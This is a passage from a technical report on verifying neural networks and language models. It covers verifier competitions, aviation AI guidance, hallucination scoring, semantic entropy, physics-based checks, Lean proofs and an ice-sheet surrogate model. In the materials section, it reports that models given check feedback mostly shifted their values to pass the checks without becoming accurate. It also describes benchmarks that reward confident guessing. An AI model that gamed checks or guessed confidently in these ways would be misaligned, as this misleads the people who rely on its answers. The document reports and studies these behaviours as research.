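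Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT gave 94 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network. ACT, another tool, reported proofs for all 200 questions about small image-reading transformers, while the winner reported proofs for 123. Almost none of those questions had known counterexamples, so the competition results could not show whether ACT's 77 extra proofs were right.

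Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, came second. It had no recorded errors, but a competition tests only a finite number of cases. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### How large a network can be

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Any problem from a large class of hard problems can be rewritten as a question about such a network, so no known method is fast in every case. Verification has still become much faster in practice. *Reluplex* describes proofs that took hours, while three tools in the 2026 competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original method to convolutional networks, but the leading tools mostly calculate quick bounds layer by layer on graphics processors and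 split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

The table gives the winning tool's results on five sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small image-reading transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
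| Traffic-sign readers with mostly two-valued parameters | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties of it. The proofs for VGG16 concern small changes to particular photographs, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values, so they do not cover photographs in general. The ACAS Xu questions cover wide ranges of distance, direction and speed. The controller questions come closest to closed-loop safety, because they include the system's motion and cover its whole range of states, but those networks are tiny and the systems have at most six state variables.

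### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence in proportion to the risk. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, suggests that authorities ask what a learned component is for, in which conditions it may operate, and whether its training data represent those conditions. Applicants should show that the component performs well on new and slightly altered inputs, including abnormal and edge cases, and explain how they will detect declining performance in service. The paper does not mention formal proof, but Ladner and colleagues cite a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for this purpose. The competition also includes Collins networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, and seven tools settled all 62 questions about them.

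Most of the detailed European guidance is still in draft. EASA's second Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. According to EASA's announcement, Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which there may be no person present during the operation. An unmanned aircraft that avoided collisions entirely by itself would probably count as advanced automation.

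The main U.S. document is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports the agency's view that the industry lacks a method for assuring AI safety. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss certification early in development.

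| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on AI trustworthiness | Proposal of November 2025, with a second planned for 2026 to apply it to specific areas of aviation |
| FAA Roadmap, Version I | Published in 2024; a plan without dates for its milestones |
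| ED-324 / ARP6983, a joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

The joint standard is meant to guide manufacturers in developing learned components and showing that they are safe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the December date and lists another working group meeting for 7 December. A US government report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), names collision avoidance as a promising use of machine learning but still describes uncertainty about how to certify it.

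## Language models: finding confident false answers

A language model can answer almost any question in any words, so nobody can list all the wrong answers in advance. Engineers can specify which answers would be wrong for a collision-avoidance network, because it chooses between only five pieces of advice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its false answers usually read as fluently as its true ones. Researchers call a plausible false statement a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

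### Three places to read a model's confidence

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but longer answers then tend to score lower. At 0.9 per token, a four-token answer gets 0.66 and a 20-token answer gets 0.12. Testers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris" and "It's Paris", neither has a probability above 0.5.

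A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure", or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Most chatbot users see only what the model states, not its token probabilities.

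Studies differ on which signal is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one study found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third found agreement better than stated confidence. The paper also shows that the ranking can change with how testers measure it, even for the same answers.

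Training also affects whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are the better guide to whether an answer is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training a model on human ratings can make its token probabilities less well calibrated, so its stated confidence may be the better guide. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites the opposite result for models trained by reinforcement learning, whose stated confidence is usually worse than their token probabilities.

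The language of the question can affect calibration more than the choice between stated confidence and token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. In English, the two signals were about equally well calibrated. In African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, so even the better signal differed from accuracy by an average of 43 percentage points.

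Extra training can reduce calibration error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the most common of several answers and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. Training the models to state their confidence better cut the calibration error of this average from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

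Good calibration reduces the number of false answers only if someone acts on the model's stated confidence. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Risk-coverage curves are therefore as useful for language models as for medical classifiers.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report how four leading models did on it in February 2026. They give each model's accuracy and its net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The other two columns can be calculated from these figures to within about a percentage point.

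| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest right answers, but it also gave far fewer wrong ones than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, covers some later models. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on 6%. The website's figure of 1.5 false answers for every right one comes from dividing 86 by 57, but the 86% applies only to the questions GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. The correct figure is about 0.65. The hallucination rate was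 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show uneven progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In July, it reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

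A test of factual questions would miss some confident errors. The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which teams of scientists used the model for biology research. The card calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

### Why imitating text produces false statements

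Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that this leads to false statements even if the text contains none.

Let $V$ be the set of valid texts that the model might plausibly write and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of texts in $E$. The classifier's test is half valid text, in the same proportions as in the training data, and half false text drawn evenly from $E$. If it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ of the test, the share of false texts that the model writes satisfies

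$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a false text that the classifier accepts. That text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The last term, $\delta$, measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between how often real text and the model's own text have a probability above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

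If the training data never mention a person's birthday, no classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so a model that imitates statements about birthdays will usually get it wrong. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the paper proves that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

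The bound does not explain every hallucination. For example, models have often invented references, even though books and articles are usually cited many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. The bound also does not make false statements unavoidable in a finished product. A developer can train the model further to say "I don't know", though it then imitates its training text less faithfully.

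### When a wrong answer costs three points

The second part of the explanation is that hallucinations survive this further training because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score below a helpful answer that contains false statements.

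Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and abstaining scores 0, then answering with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.)

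Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of 40 harder ones. On average, it gets 66 right if it answers everything and 54 if it abstains on the hard ones, so ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, favours guessing. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the average score is −36 for answering everything and +36 for abstaining on the hard questions.

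Two OpenAI models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is better. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the same answers would score about −210 per 100 questions for o4-mini and −46 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining and not from being less able to answer correctly.

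### Tests of the remedy and objections to it

Kalai and colleagues tested whether their scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. Under ordinary instructions, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. But it also cut right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points in all four models tested, so a developer seeking a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

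When the question included the scoring rules, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, from 0 to 9. The improvement at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because abstaining is pointless there and the safeguard instead chose the better of the two answers.

Stating a penalty of 1 also raised the net score without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above the stated threshold would have scored above zero.

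The experiment did not train any model under the new scoring, so it does not show that changing the leaderboards would make future models hallucinate less. The incentive is only part of the explanation, since Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on almost none, although their developers face much the same leaderboards.

Kalai and colleagues raise other objections themselves. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model could do well on the test and still guess in ordinary use. Some errors are also more serious than others. A wrong load limit for a lift is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym, and a limit that is too high is worse than one that is too low. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which may be the most useful one.

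### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. It works as follows.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with its usual randomness switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. In the standard method, which *HalluScan* (2026) describes, two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a separate language model. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer.
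3. Take the share $p_k$ of the answers in each group and compute

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

If six of ten answers give the year 1912, three give 1913 and one gives 1921, the entropy is 0.90. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. A user can set a threshold and distrust any answer whose entropy is above it.

Researchers introduced semantic entropy in 2023. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could detect confabulations, which are hallucinations that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and that it worked on new questions. Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy ranked false answers as more uncertain than true ones with an AUC of 0.595. The best run of the paper's own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other measurements,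 reached 0.825.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared 13 detectors on several models in *From Tokens to Semantics*. The table gives the AUCs of three of these detectors for GPT-5.4. The detector in the second column measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups, and the one in the third column uses the token probabilities of the same answers.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Degree of similarity | Token probabilities |
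|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a given passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions about regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

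Each task had at most 200 questions, and the one on regulatory filings had only 30, so small differences mean little. But semantic entropy was no better than guessing on four of the seven tasks.

### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, because it depends only on how the answers divide into groups, not on which group is right. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the entropy is about 0.20 whether the common answer is true or false. A sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing only the common answer, which makes the measured entropy exactly zero. Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the same spread. A model might repeat an error in this way because its training data contained a popular misconception.

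Such errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of one small model's hallucinations. In the tests by Pawar and colleagues, all the answers fell into one group for 39% of hallucinations on the ambiguous questions and 99% of those on the financial summaries.

The 99% is partly a result of how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose numerical similarity score passed a threshold, and two summaries that differ in one company name can easily pass it. The degree of similarity gave an AUC of 0.750 for GPT-5.4 on the same task, so its answers did differ in informative ways. Token probabilities help identify some of the remaining errors, but not all. Depending on the task, between 21% and 56% of hallucinations whose answers all fell into one group had lower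 token uncertainty than a typical true answer.

The two-answer safeguard has the same weakness. It left about a third of the wrong answers in place for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on many questions, which may have removed the errors most likely to vary.

### Checking answers against physical constraints

A tester needs information from outside the model to find a repeated error. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban, September 2026) presents a benchmark that takes this information from physics. Each question gives a model a measurement or a crystal structure, and a program checks the claim in the model's reply.

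In X-ray diffraction, a claimed peak must lie within 0.5° of one that the structure can produce under Bragg's law. In a microscope image, a feature cannot be larger than the field of view, which the scale bar determines. In a Raman spectrum, which records how a material scatters laser light, a claimed peak must match a real one. Three more checks compare claims about stability, electrical conduction and magnetism with calculated values in the Materials Project, the database that A-Lab used.

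If $C$ is the set of replies with at least one checkable claim and $v_i$ is the number of claims in reply $i$ that fail, the Physical-Consistency Rate is

$$\text{PCR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}[v_i = 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v_i = 0]$ is 1 if no claim fails and 0 otherwise. The table gives the rates for four of the nine models, including the highest and lowest overall.

| Model | Diffraction | Microscopy | Spectra | Calculated properties | All |
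|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.797 | 0.951 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.764 | 0.715 | 0.770 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.578 | 0.954 | 0.244 | 0.714 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.468 | 0.802 | 0.133 | 0.642 | 0.555 |

The microscopy rates are high partly because the check is weak and passes any size smaller than the whole image. The checks also make mistakes. They caught every violation that the researchers planted, but people who reviewed the rejected diffraction claims agreed with only 77% of the rejections. One of the models in that review, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a diffraction rate of 0.50. If 23% of its rejections were mistaken, its true rate would be about 0.61.

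Kurban and colleagues also scored four models for accuracy on the diffraction, spectrum and stability questions. The accuracy and consistency scores differed on an average of 22.2% of the replies. In diffraction, a claim counted as accurate only if it was within 0.1° of a true peak, so a claim off by 0.3° counted as consistent but inaccurate. In one set of 62 diffraction replies, 36 were of this kind.

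They conclude that consistency measures something different from accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because in diffraction the two scores check the same claim, one with a loose tolerance and the other with a strict one. For stability, the scores use two definitions that disagree on 19% of real materials, regardless of the model's answers. Every reply contained exactly one checkable claim, so the benchmark has not yet tested a long chain of reasoning, although its formula allows for one.

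Failed checks can also be used as feedback. When Kurban and colleagues showed the models which claims had failed and let them revise up to twice, the consistency rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.373 to 0.639, and the other three models also improved. Simply asking the models to check their work had no significant effect. But after the revisions, only 29.8% of the diffraction claims and 9.9% of the spectrum claims were accurate. Kurban and colleagues infer that the models mostly moved to values that would pass the checks, much as repaired drug structures became physically valid but stayed in the wrong place. This is plausible but not established, because the accuracy figures cover all 545 final replies, not just the 89 that the feedback made consistent.

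Token probabilities did worse than chance at detecting the violations, with an AUC of 0.315, so replies with a violation tended to have higher confidence than those without. A small language model trained on the results of the checks reached an AUC of 0.850 on kinds of constraint it had seen in training, but was close to chance on new kinds.

### What a proof checker settles

The physical checks test single claims, whereas Lean tests every step of a mathematical proof. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, rejects false steps however confident the model was, so a proof that passes is correct even if nobody has read it.

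Models can now produce such proofs on a large scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2.

The kernel verifies only that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, so people still have to check what the statement means, as with the Navier–Stokes problem. If someone translating Fermat's Last Theorem left out "positive", the statement would be false, because $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$. The kernel would accept no proof of it, so someone would probably notice the mistake. But if the translation covered only values of $n$ divisible by 4, the statement would be true and much easier to prove, since Fermat himself proved that case. The kernel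 would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

Conventions can also hide a difference between a formal statement and the version on paper. Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give zero, so a formula that is meaningless on paper for some input may have a definite value in the formal version. An assumption that nothing can satisfy is worse, because any conclusion follows from it.

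Reading the statement of Fermat's theorem takes a minute. The Navier–Stokes problem is harder because readers also have to check the formal definitions of a smooth flow, a solution and an allowed force. Readers of the unforced proof of November 2026 can skip most of the Lean code, but they have to read the final theorem, its definitions and its assumptions, including the one about the numerical profile.

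Mathematicians can test a definition by proving simple facts that it should imply, such as that a fluid at rest is a smooth solution when no force acts on it. Ideally, the test is done by a different person or program from the one that wrote the definition. If the same model translates the problem and proves the result, one misreading can affect both, so the checks are not independent, a problem A-Lab's checks also had.

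## A validation programme for a learned model, worked on an ice sheet

In most of the cases so far, researchers looked for errors after the model was built. Jakeman, Barba, Martins and O'Leary-Roseberry want developers to plan the tests before they start. Their sixteen recommendations, offered as guidance rather than a rigid checklist, cover defining the problem, verification, validation, and building credibility throughout the work, for instance by documenting the data and software. GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) quotes them as focusing on models that "learn, improve, and accelerate numerical simulations of physical systems". Their example is a network that replaces part of a computationally demanding simulation of the Humboldt Glacier, one of the largest in Greenland.

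### The network and the simulator

A glacier flows under its own weight, at a speed that depends on its thickness and on friction with the ground beneath. He, Perego and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling*, built the network behind the example. Their simulator tracks the ice thickness $H$ with the equation

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{u}}H) = f_H,$$

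where $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the ice velocity averaged over depth and $f_H$ is the gain from snow minus the loss from melting. Calculating the velocity takes most of the computing time, so the network does that part. It receives maps of thickness and friction and returns a map of velocity, which a conventional solver uses to update the thickness.

Nobody can measure the friction under a glacier directly, so He and colleagues started from a friction map inferred from measured surface speeds and generated random variations of it. They used the simulator to model 100 years with each of 300 maps, then trained the network on 280 of these runs and tested it on the other 20. Every run started from the glacier's state in 2007 and used the same low-emissions climate scenario.

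As with other hybrid models, a check on conservation of mass would pass even if the network moved ice towards the sea too slowly.

### Stating the purpose and the quantity to be predicted

The model is meant to estimate how much the glacier will have added to sea level by 2100. It must therefore predict the change in the mass of ice that can raise sea level, which excludes ice that is already floating.

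A model can predict how much ice remains well and still be much worse at predicting how much is lost. Suppose a glacier with 100 units of ice loses 20, and a model predicts a loss of 18. The 2-unit error is 2.5% of the remaining ice but 10% of the loss. The results of He and colleagues show a similar pattern. Over 100 years, the ice thickness computed with the network was within 3% of the simulator's, while the change in mass differed by up to about 10%.

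The reported velocity error of 0.4% appears to be a squared error. On the test maps, the sum of the squared errors was 0.36% of the sum of the squared velocities. The square root of that ratio is 6%, which is closer to what most readers would understand by a relative error.

Choosing a model by its velocity error could make the mass prediction worse. He and colleagues tried a training method that gives more weight to places where the network does badly. It cut the squared velocity error on test maps by 40%, but also seemed to make the network slightly underestimate ice loss. They do not know the cause or whether the same would happen on other glaciers.

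### Separating the conditions

Jakeman and colleagues ask developers to specify separately the conditions for verification, parameter fitting, validation and use. For the Humboldt network, these could be as follows.

| Step | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Verification | An idealised glacier, then new friction maps for Humboldt, with the simulator as the reference |
| Parameter fitting | Measured surface speeds, used to infer the friction |
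| Validation | Measurements that played no part in the fitting, such as thinning since 2007 |
| Use | The year 2100, under every climate scenario of interest |

Writing this down reveals gaps before anyone trains a network. He et al. used only a low-emissions scenario, so under a warmer one the ice could thin beyond anything in the training data. The surface speeds can't be used for validation, because the friction map was chosen to reproduce them.

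### Convergence and random seeds

Theory does not predict how fast a network's error should fall as developers add training data, but they can still measure the rate. A study by He and colleagues did this on an idealised glacier. The table gives the mean squared velocity error on test maps, in units of 0.0001. Each column is for a different distance over which friction stays similar.

| Friction maps used in training | 80 km | 40 km | 20 km |
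|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.74 | 2.09 | 2.92 |
| 280 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 2.54 |
| 380 | 0.36 | 1.05 | 2.28 |

Roughly doubling the number of maps halved the error where friction varied slowly but cut it by only 22% where friction varied over 20 km, a difference that a single test score would not have shown. If the 20 km error kept falling at that rate, the network would need about 100,000 maps to reach the error in the 80 km column.

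Refining the simulator's grid had a less regular effect. At 80 km the test error fell with each refinement, but at 40 km and 20 km it fell and then rose on the finest grid. Random variation between training runs might explain the rise. Jakeman and colleagues recommend testing for such variation by retraining with several random seeds, but He and colleagues report only one result for each setting.

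### From measurements to the prediction for 2100

All these errors are differences between the network and the simulator. Validation also has to compare their combined predictions with the real glacier. Measurements from 2007 to 2026 cover about a fifth of the period from 2007 to 2100, and the combined model may match them for the wrong reasons. For example, a friction map that is too slippery could compensate for ice that is too stiff in the simulator, until the glacier changes enough that the two errors no longer cancel.

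Jakeman and colleagues want the final prediction to carry every source of uncertainty. If the sources are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{network}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{friction}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{climate}}^2 + \dots$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 5% of the predicted loss for the network, 10% for friction and 20% for the climate. If these errors are independent, the total standard deviation is 22.9%. Halving the network's error would reduce the total only to 22.5%, while leaving out the climate error would reduce it to 11.2% and make the prediction look about twice as certain as it is. He et al. estimated the spread of possible ice losses from 2,000 new friction maps under a single climate scenario. That spread reflects friction alone, so it is too narrow to use as a forecast range for 2100.

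The formula also has no term for processes missing from the simulator. He and colleagues used simplified equations of ice flow and assumed that the glacier cannot spread beyond its present outline. Jakeman and colleagues say that such uncertainty about the model's structure should be assessed, but acknowledge that it is hard to quantify. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, suggest comparing competing models of the same process. This gives some idea of the uncertainty, but models that all omit the same process can agree closely and all be wrong, and no measurement before 2100 will show conclusively whether they are.

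### Sandia's levels of evidence

Oberkampf and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre that works on nuclear weapons, developed a maturity model for simulations. It scores a simulation from 0 to 3 on each of six elements: geometric detail, physics, checks of the code, checks of the numerical solution, validation, and analysis of uncertainty. The required level rises with the consequences of an error and with how much the decision depends on the simulation. The table shows this for validation.

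| Level | Consequence and typical use | Comparison with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low; early exploration | Little or none |
| 1 | Moderate; help with a design | Some, but not directly relevant to the use, or with large or unknown measurement errors |
| 2 | High; support for approving a system | Some key quantities, with some peer review |
| 3 | High; decisions based on the simulation | All important quantities, in directly relevant conditions, with independent review |

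Researchers could use the Humboldt network at level 0 to decide where to survey the ground under the ice. The use with the most serious consequences, setting the height of a sea wall from the network's output alone, would need level 3. But level 3 requires measurements in directly relevant conditions, and nobody has any from 2100.

The scores measure how thorough the work was, not how accurate the predictions are. A team that discovers a large uncertainty it had ignored can earn a higher score without improving its predictions. Oberkampf and colleagues also advise against averaging the six scores, comparing this to judging a chain by the average strength of its links.

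The validation score can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, because a match with measurements means little if the program may contain errors. This limit has an effect only when a verification score is 0, since a simulation with level 1 verification can still reach level 3, the highest level, for validation.

The original scale suits learned models poorly, since it gives any model based entirely on statistical fits a physics score of 0. Sandia has therefore adapted it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* lists six questions for learned models:

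- whether the data represent the cases of interest
- whether the model preserves the necessary physics
- whether the code is sound
- whether the developers can explain the results to users
- whether predictions match data kept out of training
- which uncertainties they can reduce

*A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes maturity levels for the question about explanations. At the highest level, a team that uses a model nobody can interpret must rigorously justify choosing it over a simpler one, and reviewers from outside the institution must examine the work. The levels were still under development in August 2024.

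### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem when drug companies use learned models to support claims about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality. By January 2025 it had experience with more than 500 submissions that included such models. That month it published a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which the law firm Sterne Kessler summarises in seven steps. A company defines the model's role and scope (steps 1 and 2), assesses the risk (step 3), writes, carries out and documents a plan for testing the model (steps 4 to 6), and judges whether the model is adequate for its use (step 7).

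The risk depends on the decision consequence, meaning how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, and on the model's influence. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, quotes the draft as defining influence by the weight of the model's evidence "relative to other contributing evidence". Suppose a model checks whether vials contain the right dose. Its influence is high if it is the only check, and lower if a laboratory also weighs samples from every batch. With the laboratory check, the model needs less evidence to support it, although a wrong dose would be just as dangerous.

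This resembles Sandia's rule, and the same reasoning would apply to a sea wall. An official who has several projections of ice loss depends less on any one of them. But the other projections help only if their errors are independent, as with A-Lab's two checks. Five networks trained on one ice simulator would all inherit that simulator's mistakes.

Jakeman and colleagues judge a model against its stated purpose instead of using fixed levels or a risk matrix. This suits the variety of scientific work but makes it easier for a developer to stop testing too soon.

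The FDA's website still lists its guidance as a draft, "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not be binding. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that several senior officials, including the commissioner and the chief AI officer, left the agency in 2026, which made the pace of its AI policy uncertain. In November, the FDA (2026) still called a regulatory framework for the technology "a key priority".

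### Which steps would find a confident error

Much of the programme concerns average accuracy and good record-keeping. Three steps are more likely to expose a confident error. The first is specifying the conditions of use, which shows where a prediction goes beyond the evidence. The other two are validating on independent measurements and including every source of uncertainty. Retraining with different seeds can also reveal some errors, but not errors that all the retrained models share, like those in the forecasts of Hurricane Lee.

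None of these steps guarantees that anyone will look for the cases in which a model fails. He and colleagues noticed the possible bias in ice loss only because they ran all 2,000 new friction maps through the full simulator as well as the version with the network. At the average times they report, these runs take about 69 hours of computing with the full simulator and 13 with the network version. A developer who skipped the simulator runs to save time would have had no sign of the bias.

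If the bias is known, a smaller number of simulator runs can correct it. He and colleagues suggest combining many cheap runs with a few expensive ones. In its simplest form, the corrected average loss is

$$\bar{Q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{\text{net}}(\beta_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[Q_{\text{sim}}(\beta_j) - Q_{\text{net}}(\beta_j)\bigr],$$

where $Q_{\text{net}}$ and $Q_{\text{sim}}$ are the losses computed with the network and with the simulator alone, the $\beta$ are friction maps, and $n$ is much smaller than $N$. If the network's average over 2,000 maps is 90 units and the simulator's loss is 5 units higher on average over 50 maps, the corrected figure is 95. This removes the network's average bias relative to the simulator but leaves the simulator's own errors.

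### Cost, thresholds and full applications

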